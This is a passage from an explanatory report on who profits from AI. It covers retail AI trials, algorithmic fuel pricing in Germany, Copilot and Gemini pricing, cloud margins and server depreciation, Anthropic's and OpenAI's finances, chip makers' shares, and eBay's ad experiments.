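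The payment-dispute test is the closest of the seven to fraud prevention. Sellers had been ignoring more than half of their disputes, and the outsourced workers mostly answered with standard templates. The company's own analysts found that the AI system won more cases, but they did not report whether the difference could be due to chance. Winning a dispute moves a loss from the seller to the customer or the bank. It reduces total losses only if it discourages people from making false claims.

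Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses with positive effects on sales together added about $5 of sales per consumer a year. That is probably too high for the average customer. More than half comes from the search test, which covered only people searching in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, languages that the old system handled badly. The calculation also assumes that a typical consumer asks the chatbot a question every two months, and it leaves out the possible loss on Google ads.

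The company's profit from those sales would be smaller still. If it kept 20 cents of each extra dollar, $5 of sales would bring in $1 before the cost of the AI. By mid-2025 the company was sending more than a billion requests a day to its AI tools, across more than 60 uses. At an illustrative price of a hundredth of a cent per request, a billion requests a day would cost $36.5 million a year. The return could still be high, since the platform has hundreds of millions of active buyers, but Fang and colleagues did not measure profit.

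Customers did not return more goods or give worse ratings, so there is no sign that the AI led them to buy things they regretted. But managers chose the seven uses because they looked promising, and one of the researchers worked for the company and two others consulted for it. The results are good evidence about these seven uses, but they don't reliably show what a retailer would gain from an average one.

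### Pricing software at German petrol stations

A company can also profit from an algorithm without serving customers better or cutting its costs. In 2017, algorithmic pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in Germany. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effect on margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price of fuel, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024).

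The study had no list of the stations that used the software, so it looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed in several ways within a few weeks, for example by starting to react faster to rivals. About 30 per cent of stations showed such a change, mostly around the middle of 2017.

Comparing these stations with the rest could mislead, because a station might buy the software when it expects its market to change. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict which of its stations would adopt, since a chain-wide decision is less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

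When German petrol stations adopted algorithmic pricing software, margins rose at those with competitors nearby but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. An early version of the study by Assad, Clark and colleagues put that increase at 28 per cent. For a station earning a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would add just over 2 cents a litre, or about €1.12 to the price of 50 litres.

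Greater efficiency doesn't easily explain this pattern. If the software had cut costs or matched prices better to demand, stations without competitors should have gained too, and so should a station that adopted when its rival did not. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, concluded that the software may have weakened competition. This can happen without any agreement between stations. For example, each program may respond to a price cut so quickly that cutting prices no longer wins customers, so both stations do better by keeping prices high.

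The higher margin is a return on the software for the stations, but most of it is a transfer from drivers, whose consumer surplus falls. The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers could not observe what software the stations ran, so they inferred adoption from changes in prices.

### AI features in office software

Software companies earn money from AI features by selling them separately, raising the price of products that include them, or giving them away to keep customers from leaving.

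Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs, is the most prominent AI feature with its own price. It had more than 30 million paid seats, or user licences, by July 2026 (Xinhua, *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct*, 2026). Microsoft 365 as a whole had 470 million paid seats in October (Redmond, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, 2026), so about one seat in 16 included the assistant.

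Microsoft launched Copilot at $30 per user a month. At that price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, or about 3 per cent of Microsoft's $331.8 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, so the true figure is probably lower. Microsoft also sells Copilot in a bundle called E7, with security software and tools for managing AI agents. E7 has millions of paid seats, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). The bundle has a single price, so any split of its revenue between Copilot and the other products is partly arbitrary.

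In October Microsoft did not give a new figure for the number of Copilot users, but said that daily users had risen by nearly 50 per cent in a quarter. That increase doesn't show how many of the paid seats people use. Companies that pay for idle seats may cancel them at renewal.

Microsoft hasn't disclosed what Copilot costs to run. The best-known figure for a similar product dates from 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft charged $10 a month for GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, and was losing more than $20 a month on the average user. Some users cost Microsoft as much as $80. GitHub Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers by January 2026. If an assistant loses money on each user, its losses grow as it adds users, unless the price or the running cost changes.

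Microsoft has since begun to base some charges on use. GitHub began to bill for heavy use, and Millward reports that the credits its customers spend on AI agents have more than doubled. From 1 December 2026 Microsoft also bills small businesses by default for some uses of Copilot beyond their licence, up to a limit that they can set to zero. Charging by use protects Microsoft from losses on its heaviest users, but makes customers consider whether each task is worth the money.

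Google instead raised the price of a whole product. In January 2025 it stopped selling Gemini as a $20-a-month addition to its Workspace office software, included it in its business plans, and raised their prices. Business Standard, for example, went from $12 to $14 per user a month. That $2 increase brings in $200 a month for every 100 users, the same amount Google would have received if ten of them had bought the separate assistant. If one in 16 had bought it, as with Microsoft's seats, Google would have received about $125.

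The extra $2 is not all a return to AI. Google might have raised its prices anyway, as software companies often do, and it has to pay to run Gemini for many more people. It may also have lost some customers who did not want the assistant.

Since 2023, Zoom has given paying customers of its video-meeting software an assistant, AI Companion, at no extra charge. It summarises meetings, among other things. A free feature like this covers its cost if it stops enough customers from leaving. Suppose a subscription earns $12 a month after direct costs and the feature costs 20 cents a month per subscriber. The company then breaks even if about 1.7 per cent of its current subscribers would have left without the feature. A company could measure this by withholding the feature from some subscribers, but companies rarely publish such tests. If every rival offers the same feature, none of them gains customers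 from it, but each has to keep paying to run it.

AI can also reduce what software companies earn. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in mid-2026, in which 32 per cent said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. The survey did not collect data on how much the products would have cost.

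### Growth at companies that invest in AI

The evidence so far concerns particular products, but other researchers have compared whole companies to see whether those that invest more in AI do better. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) compared growth at listed American companies between 2010 and 2018. They measured investment by the share of a company's employees with AI skills, identified from a database of 535 million people's job histories.

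Over the eight years, a company with a large increase in AI staff (one standard deviation) saw its sales rise by an extra 19.5 per cent, its employment by 18.1 per cent and its market value by 22.3 per cent, compared with an otherwise similar company. The companies also brought out more new products, and the effect was strongest at those that were already large.

Sales and employment rose by almost the same proportion, and Babina and colleagues found no gain in sales per worker or in overall productivity. The companies sold more things using more people and equipment, so their costs grew too. Total profit can rise this way even if a company earns no more on each dollar of sales.

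Such comparisons can mislead because companies that invest in AI may differ from others in ways that would have made them grow faster anyway. Suppose well-run companies grow by 8 per cent a year and the rest by 3 per cent, and AI has no effect on either. If three quarters of the companies that adopt AI are well run, but only a quarter of those that don't, the adopters will grow by 6.75 per cent and the others by 4.25 per cent. That gap of 2.5 percentage points a year is slightly larger than the difference in sales growth that Babina and colleagues found.

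They checked for selection in several ways. Companies that later invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and their growth increased only two or three years after they invested. Because AI graduates were scarce, companies that had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research could hire AI specialists more easily when demand took off. These companies invested more in AI for a reason that had little to do with their prospects, and they too grew faster.

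The checks make it more likely that AI caused some of the growth, but they can't rule out every alternative. A company with ties to leading universities may also hire better managers and non-AI engineers, though Babina and colleagues found that the universities' overall ranking and strength in computer science did not account for the result. Their data also end in 2018, before companies used generative AI.

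Later studies offer mixed evidence on profit. Morse and Nain found that companies which built AI into their own inventions increased their output and profits faster, but also needed more capital. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) reports that, among makers of medical devices, each additional AI device was associated with nearly 5 per cent higher labour productivity. It linked AI devices to higher profit margins under one statistical method but not another.

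*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that large American companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. Outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may have more reason to try AI, which could hide a benefit from adopting it.

Part of the confusion comes from treating very different uses of AI as one thing. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in companies and found that only four recorded what the companies used it for. A fraud model, a sales chatbot and a tool for summarising meetings all count as adoption, and an average across them may not describe any of them well.

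### How many companies report higher profit

Estimates of how many companies use AI vary with how surveys weight firms and word their questions. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared two US surveys from late 2025. One found that 18 per cent of firms used AI. The other found 78 per cent, but it weighted firms by their number of employees, so its figure approximates the share of people who work for a firm that uses AI. Large companies, which count for more in that survey, are more likely to use AI. Castellacci notes that 7 per cent of American firms report using AI when asked about producing goods or services, and 17 per cent when asked about any business function.

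Far fewer companies report a financial effect from AI than report using it. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 37 per cent of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6 per cent attributed 5 per cent or more of profit to AI and called the effect significant, but 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive. About 20 per cent said running costs had limited their use of AI.

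In a Japanese survey, the company Members questioned 1,003 executives and managers involved with AI at businesses with at least 500 employees. More than 70 per cent reported that AI had reduced the labour they needed, but fewer than 10 per cent reported higher sales or profit, according to クラウド Watch's *企業のAI活用効果、「工数削減」は7割超も「売上・利益増」は1割未満* (2026).

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said that it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Both answers are self-reported, and expectations may be a poor guide. TechInformed reported that a July 2026 paper from the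 US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

The surveys disagree partly because they asked different people different questions. McKinsey counted any contribution to profit, however small, and a respondent who likes AI might credit it with some profit. McKinsey and Members also sell services to companies that want to use technology better, while Yotzov and colleagues include central bank and university economists. None of the respondents could observe what their company would have earned without AI. The most cautious reading is that many companies using AI had saved some labour by 2026, but only a small minority could point to a large gain in profit.

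Whether saved labour becomes profit depends on how a firm uses the time and how it charges clients. Castellacci describes an assistant that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought from the software company SAP in 2025 and connected to its records of past projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG gains if they use that time for more paid work, or if it needs fewer consultants. If it charges by the hour and has no other work to fill the time, its revenue could fall. Competitors can buy the same assistant, but not the 200,000 pages of internal KPMG documents that make it useful, so KPMG is more likely to keep the gain than a firm with no such archive.

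## What cloud providers and AI model developers have earned

Companies that sell AI publish more about what they earn from it than companies that use it do. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet report the revenue and profit of their cloud divisions every quarter, and Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Cloud providers and model developers have both grown very fast. Their profits are harder to interpret, partly because the cloud divisions mix AI with older services and their profit depends on a guess about how long AI chips will stay useful.

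### Renting computers and reselling models

A cloud provider first pays for buildings, power connections and chips. It can then rent out the machines, often under multi-year contracts in which the customer pays for capacity even if it goes unused. Or it can sell access to AI models, charging by volume of use and sharing the proceeds with the developer.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers AI models through a service called Bedrock. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) describe how this works for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*. The customer pays through an AWS bill, but Anthropic is the legal seller and records the whole payment as revenue. AWS receives a fee for the computing and a share of the sale.

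Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude this way. AWS charges Anthropic $40 for computing that costs AWS $30, and takes another $10 as its share of the sale. If AWS had only rented out the machines, it would have made $10 on $40 of revenue, a margin of 25 per cent. With its share of the sale, it makes $20 on $50, a margin of 40 per cent. But it also takes more risk, because nobody has made a multi-year commitment to use the machines.

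Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock had an operating margin of about 55 per cent in early 2026. It accounted for only 4 per cent of AWS's revenue but 30 per cent of the year's increase in gross profit. Amazon publishes no accounts for Bedrock, so these numbers come from a financial model that SemiAnalysis sells to investors.

Plain rental seems to have much lower margins. The Information reported in October 2025 that Oracle had made a gross profit of about $125 million, or 14 per cent, on roughly $900 million of revenue from renting out Nvidia servers over three months. Oracle soon told investors to expect gross margins of 30 to 40 per cent from such contracts. Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, told Axios that the large providers' margins on AI were "meaningfully less than traditional cloud". This is consistent with a high margin at Bedrock, since rental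 made up more than 80 per cent of the AI business at Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

### How long a server lasts

A provider spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects the server to be useful, a period it sets itself within accounting rules.

Suppose a provider buys $12 billion of servers, rents them out for $5 billion a year, and spends $1.5 billion a year on electricity, staff and repairs.

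| | Assumed life of six years | Assumed life of four years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $2 billion a year | $3 billion a year, then nothing |
| Profit in each of years 1 to 4 | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Profit in each of years 5 and 6 | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Total profit over six years | $9 billion | $9 billion |

Assuming the servers last four years instead of six cuts profit in the early years by two thirds, and the operating margin from 30 per cent to 10. If the servers earn rent for six years, total profit is the same under either assumption. If newer chips make them worthless after four, the provider will have made only $2 billion in total. If it had assumed six years, it would by then have reported $6 billion of profit, and would have to write off the servers' remaining $4 billion of book value at once.

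In January 2023 Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, which reduced its depreciation that year by $3.9 billion. Google Cloud reported its first quarterly profit, $191 million, for the same quarter, and the new assumption may well account for all of it. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

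The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the large technology companies were depreciating their computing equipment over too many years, and would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Since then, a shortage of computing has kept customers renting older chips, which supports the companies' longer depreciation periods. But rents during a shortage are weak evidence of what a chip bought in 2026 will earn in 2031.

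Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 49 per cent more than a year earlier, while its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If servers made up 60 per cent of that spending, depreciation on them would be $5.1 billion a year over six years, or $7.7 billion a year over four.

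### The three largest cloud businesses

In 2025, AWS, Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division and Google Cloud together earned about $110 billion in operating income. The table shows capital expenditure for each parent company as a whole, because none of them reports it for the cloud alone. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and Microsoft's includes long leases.

| | Revenue, 2025 | Operating income, 2025 | Operating margin, 2025 | Operating margin, second quarter of 2026 | Parent's capital expenditure, 2025 |
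|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $129 billion | $46 billion | 35% | 39% | About $130 billion |
| Microsoft Intelligent Cloud | About $120 billion | About $50 billion | 42% | 41% | About $118 billion |
| Google Cloud | $59 billion | $14 billion | 24% | 36% | $91 billion |

Margins at AWS and Google Cloud rose while both were spending heavily on AI, but Amazon executives declined to attribute the increase to AI, Axios reports. Alphabet executives warned that costly new capacity would put pressure on Google Cloud's margin, though it rose slightly in the next quarter, to 36.2 per cent.

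Much of this profit comes from storage, databases and ordinary computing that customers bought before generative AI. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that in the first quarter of 2026 AI brought in 10 per cent of revenue at AWS, 27 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 36 per cent at Google Cloud. For AWS that implies an annual run rate of about $15 billion in AI revenue, in line with what Amazon disclosed that spring. Microsoft put the run rate of its AI business at $37 billion in April 2026, which appears to include its Copilot assistants as well as rented computing. Neither company said how much profit it made on these sales.

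Companies also define their cloud divisions differently. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, but Alphabet records much of the cost of developing it outside the division, so the division's profit leaves out a large cost of what it sells. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues go too far, though, when they call the rise in Google Cloud's margin "an illusion" for this reason.

### Advertising and cloud inside Alphabet

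Alphabet allows the most direct comparison between embedding machine learning in products and selling AI, because it does both on a large scale under one set of accounting rules. Google Services covers search, YouTube and other advertising, plus subscriptions, app sales and devices. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
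| Google Services revenue | 87.1 | 96.3 | +9.2 |
| Google Cloud revenue | 15.2 | 30.7 | +15.6 |
| Google Services operating income | 33.5 | 39.2 | +5.6 |
| Google Services operating income without fines | 37.0 | 40.2 | +3.1 |
| Google Cloud operating income | 3.6 | 11.1 | +7.5 |
| Other Bets, such as self-driving cars | −1.4 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| Shared research and corporate costs | −4.5 | −7.7 | −3.2 |
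| Alphabet's operating income | 31.2 | 40.6 | +9.3 |

Fines inflate the reported growth in Google Services' profit. The division bore a $3.5 billion fine from the European Commission in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, Rijo reports, Alphabet booked $1.0 billion for two fines under the European Union's Digital Markets Act. If Google Services also bore this charge, its profit excluding fines rose by 8 per cent, compared with 17 per cent as reported. If Alphabet booked the charge elsewhere, the rise excluding fines was below 8 per cent.

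Google Services earned about three and a half times as much as Google Cloud in the latest quarter. The gap is wider over the two years to March 2026, when Google Services made $273 billion in operating income and Google Cloud made $26 billion, according to the quarterly figures in opencapital.sh's *segment operating income*.

Google Cloud also supplied 62 per cent of Alphabet's increase in revenue over the year. Its profit tripled, rising by $7.5 billion, more than twice the underlying gain at Google Services. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, profit at Google Services, which includes advertising, fell from $40.1 billion to $39.2 billion, while Google Cloud's more than doubled from $5.3 billion.

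Google Cloud earned $11.12 billion, or 22 per cent of the combined profit of Google Cloud and Google Services. Dividing each division's profit by Alphabet's total of $40.58 billion would give 27 per cent for Google Cloud and 96 per cent for Google Services. These percentages add up to well over 100 because Alphabet's total also subtracts the losses of Other Bets and the costs it doesn't assign to any division.

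Those unassigned costs, mainly for shared AI research, reached about $7.7 billion in the quarter. If Google Cloud were charged for all of them, its profit would fall from $11.1 billion to about $3.5 billion, and a year earlier it would have lost about $0.9 billion. This assumption is extreme because the research also improves search and advertising, and the total includes ordinary corporate costs. Even on that assumption, Google Cloud's profit would have grown by $4.3 billion, more than the underlying gain at Google Services.

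Some of the growth came from selling computers rather than renting them out. Google has begun to sell complete systems built around the TPU, its own AI chip, and Alphabet called these sales "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth", according to Rijo. Because a sale brings in all its revenue at once, while a rental contract spreads it over several years, Google Cloud's growth could slow abruptly if customers stopped buying systems. However, Alphabet had $567.7 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly for cloud services and equal to about four and a half years of Google Cloud's sales at the latest rate.

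Nobody outside Alphabet can calculate which division earns more on the money invested in it. The two share data centres, and each bears a portion of the running costs (Alphabet, *FAQs and General Information*). Alphabet also says it doesn't use asset information to evaluate its divisions (*Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*). Capital expenditure now exceeds the cash the whole company generates, and free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter and minus $9.1 billion in the third. Alphabet's long-term debt rose to $125.1 billion from $21.6 billion a year earlier (Wheatley (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*), and in June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares (Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and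 more than $300 billion in 2027.

Google Cloud's profit of $11.1 billion was 28 per cent of Google Services' profit. Even if all of Google Cloud's profit came from AI, embedded machine learning would have earned Alphabet more as long as it produced over 28 per cent of Google Services' profit. If AI's share of Google Cloud's profit was the same as its estimated 36 per cent share of revenue in early 2026, that threshold falls to about 10 per cent.

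### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About 80 per cent came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*.

Anthropic measures what it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by spending on computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion.

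Most of the spending on computing went to research. In the first half of the year, computing cost about $55 for every $100 of revenue, of which serving customers accounted for about $15, or $2.4 billion in total. Kahn gives a further $9.7 billion for research and development computing. That would bring the total to $12.1 billion, or $74 for every $100 of revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the efficiency figures. The $9.7 billion may include other research costs, such as salaries.

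Anthropic's profit depends heavily on the measure used. It had a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half, nearly all of it from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed these investors, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the business. Excluding this and some other items, including pay in shares, Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, of which it spent only $482 million on capital expenditure.

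Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to computing that Anthropic bought at short notice. Quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from well over 100 per cent to 47 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg report that put the adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11 per cent. The operating loss was 3 per cent of revenue, and most of the difference is probably pay in shares, which is a real cost to the other shareholders.

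For every $100 that customers paid Anthropic in the second quarter, it spent about $48 on computing and $43 on staff, sales and other costs, leaving $8 of operating profit. If its computing suppliers had an operating margin of 35 per cent, they kept about $17 of the $48, twice as much as Anthropic. At a margin of 15 per cent, closer to Oracle's reported figure, they kept about $7. Anthropic had no operating profit in the third quarter, so any profit from this trade went to its suppliers.

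Barclays has estimated that cloud providers receive $35 to $40 of every $100 that model developers earn. Their share of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was higher, and closer to the half that Bornstein and colleagues estimated in 2023. The share depends on whether training is included. For serving customers alone, Anthropic's suppliers received less than half the share Barclays estimated. With training included, they received more than Anthropic's revenue in 2025, when its model development outpaced its sales.

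Differences in accounting also make cloud providers look more profitable than model developers. A cloud provider spreads the cost of a chip over five or six years. Anthropic deducts the cost of renting computing power to train a model when it pays the bill, even though the model may bring in revenue for a year or more afterwards. A developer training ever larger models will therefore report less profit than its existing models earn. But it has to keep spending on training, because it would soon lose customers to better models if it stopped.

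Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are far larger than its sales. In its October prospectus, it reported committing at least $475 billion to cloud computing, including $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Deals to lease chips brought the total to as much as $750 billion by Kahn's count and roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's. A week later, the amended filing put the total at $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

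Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 per cent of the $630 billion in its seven largest agreements, so it owes about $441 billion whatever happens to demand. As of June, its customers had promised it only about $10.8 billion of future business. Most of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If prices for AI fell by half and use did not rise, Anthropic's revenue would fall by half while most of its computing bill stayed the same.

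### OpenAI and its payments to Microsoft

OpenAI publishes no full accounts, so its figures come from announcements and press reports and are older. It reportedly had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and used up about $8 billion of cash. In March 2026 it said revenue had reached $2 billion a month. Many of its users pay nothing, so its computing costs are higher relative to sales than those of a company that sells mainly to businesses.

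Microsoft sells cloud computing to OpenAI and also takes a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 per cent. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that these payments would continue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total, and that Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's revenue is $2 billion a month, a 20 per cent share comes to $4.8 billion a year. This income is unusually profitable because Microsoft has to supply nothing extra in return.

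Documents that the writer Ed Zitron published in November 2025 suggest that OpenAI pays Microsoft much more for computing than it does in revenue share. In the first nine months of that year, OpenAI spent about $8.7 billion running its models on Azure, excluding training. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue over the same period was about $866 million, after subtracting what Microsoft paid back.

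Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025. It records its share of OpenAI's losses separately from the results of its cloud division, Intelligent Cloud. In the quarter to September 2025, these losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion but did not reduce the operating income of Intelligent Cloud, which benefited from OpenAI's payments for computing.

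### Profits that pass through to chip makers

Cloud providers pass much of what they receive to chipmakers. Nvidia's operating income was about $130 billion in the year to January 2026, on revenue of $216 billion. Its operating income exceeded the combined 2025 operating income of AWS, Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud and Google Cloud, even though a large part of the cloud profit was unrelated to AI.

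Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre. If a provider spends $100 on a data centre and $60 of that goes to Nvidia, about $42 is Nvidia's gross profit, because Nvidia's gross margin was about 70 per cent. The provider has to recover that $42 from its customers, along with its other costs, before it makes a profit.

Some of Nvidia's suppliers also have strong market positions. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, made an operating profit of about $62 billion in 2025, which includes profit from chips for phones and other devices. South Korea's SK hynix, which makes the fast memory that AI processors need, doubled its operating profit to 47 trillion won, about $33 billion.

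Comparing yearly profits, however, exaggerates the chip makers' eventual share. Nvidia records its whole profit on a processor at the time of sale, while the cloud provider that buys it will record profit for another five or six years. In a boom, sales of new chips are very large compared with the stock already in use, so the chip makers' profits rise first. If the processors stay busy, the cloud providers' share will rise later.

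Providers can also keep some of the chip maker's margin by designing their own processors. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in November 2025 that Amazon's Trainium chips handled more than half of the usage on Bedrock, its service for accessing AI models. Customers who buy a model's output rarely care which chip produced it, so Amazon can replace Nvidia's processors more easily on Bedrock than in machines that customers program themselves. Google does the same with its TPUs. This is one reason AWS and Google Cloud may be able to earn more from AI than Oracle or CoreWeave, which depend mostly on Nvidia.

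### Reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic

HSBC estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the large clouds' outstanding AI orders, but some cloud companies are more dependent on them than that share indicates. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion its business customers had contracted to pay in future. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's orders were two and a half times Azure's annual revenue, and that 80 to 90 per cent or more of customers of Amazon's Bedrock used Anthropic's models.

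The usual reply is that these two companies' demand for computing comes from their many customers. Tully reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each paid more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. If one of them switched from Claude to another model, the new supplier would need computing too. Anthropic also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, so it was in no danger of missing a payment soon.

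A second reply is that, while computing is scarce, a provider that lost a large tenant could rent the machines to someone else, perhaps at a higher price. That works if only one developer is in trouble, but not if demand for AI disappoints generally, because OpenAI and Anthropic would then cut back at the same time and every provider would have spare machines. Jason Helfstein, an analyst at Oppenheimer, told Axios that the price will fall if the industry builds too much capacity.

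Alphabet has taken on some of this risk beyond its own data centres. Its quarterly filing lists $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, according to Rijo. Google would have to pay if the tenants did not. The guarantees do not reduce profit today, but they would cost Google most when its own capacity was hardest to fill.

### Clouds that invest in their customers

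In February 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its orders from AWS. In April, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Google agreed the same month to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Critics call these deals circular financing, because the money a cloud provider invests can return to it as revenue.

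Suppose a provider invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the provider's computing. The provider reports $10 billion of revenue and, at a 35 per cent margin, $3.5 billion of operating income. It gets its $10 billion back but spends $6.5 billion supplying the computing, so in effect it has bought shares in the developer for $6.5 billion. The reported profit was real if the shares turn out to be worth $10 billion or more. If the developer fails, the provider has given away its computing and will have to write off the investment. Telephone equipment makers lent money to their customers in a similar way around 2000, and lost much of it when those customers went bankrupt.

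The evidence so far is against the critics in Anthropic's case. Mowshowitz points out that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it had used a net total of only about $10 billion of investors' money, and customers had paid for most of its computing. The critics' argument is stronger against OpenAI, which spent far more than it took in during 2025. It could also become stronger against Anthropic if the company's revenue doesn't grow as fast as its commitments.

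Alphabet's accounts contain one clear case of a contract with a related company. Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's $567.7 billion of future revenue, or about 3 per cent, which is too little to explain Google Cloud's growth.

Changes in the value of cloud providers' shareholdings also affect their net income, but not their operating income. Alphabet gained $10.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2025 and lost $8.7 billion on them a year later, so its net income fell by 24 per cent even though its operating income rose by 30 per cent. Alphabet's net income is therefore an imperfect measure of what it earns from AI, because it partly reflects changes in the market value of companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX.

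## How experiments attribute revenue to machine learning

Large platforms run thousands of experiments at once, partly to estimate how much each change to their algorithms adds to revenue. Advertisers run their own experiments to find out whether their ads increase sales. These results matter to the platforms too, since advertisers have little reason to keep paying for better predictions that don't increase sales.

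### From a measured gain to a profit figure

In an A/B test, the two groups of users differ beforehand only by chance, so a revenue gap too large for chance to explain must come from the new model. The test doesn't measure what the model cost, so that gap is not yet profit.

Suppose a new model raises revenue per user by 2 per cent, from $10.00 to $10.20, over a two-week test. The platform has 100 million users, and running the new model costs an extra 5 cents per user every two weeks. The table compares the first year's profit if the measured gain is accurate with the profit if it is twice the true gain.

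| | True gain is 2% | True gain is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue per user, every two weeks | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Extra computing per user, every two weeks | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Yearly gain after computing | $390 million | $130 million |
| Cost of developing the model | $60 million | $60 million |
| Extra profit in the first year | $330 million | $70 million |

Halving the revenue gain cuts the extra profit by almost four fifths, because the costs stay the same. A company that moderately overestimates its revenue gains can therefore greatly overestimate its return.

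### eBay's search ads

eBay found out by experiment that its search ads did far less than its sales data had suggested. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe tests that the company ran in 2012.

In one test, eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine for searches that included the word "eBay", and kept buying them on Google for comparison. Users clicked unpaid links to eBay instead, which replaced 99.5 per cent of the lost ad clicks, because people who searched for the company's name were already trying to reach its site.

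eBay also tested ads on searches that didn't mention its name, such as searches for a type of product. It couldn't randomly assign individual searchers, so it used the 210 regional media markets into which advertisers divide the United States. It switched off its Google ads in about 30 per cent of them for two months and compared sales with markets where the ads continued. Sales fell by less than 1 per cent, which could have been chance.

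eBay's sales were higher at the times and places where it spent more on ads, largely because people who want to buy something search more, which leads to more ad clicks and more sales. Without an experiment, an analyst might use this correlation to estimate the return on ad spending. The table compares the return on investment that this method implies with the one the experiment found.

| Method | Return on investment | Amount returned per dollar of ads |
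|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ad spending and sales | More than 4,100% | More than $42 |
| The same, adjusted for place and date | More than 1,400% | More than $15 |
| Experiment | −63% | $0.37 |

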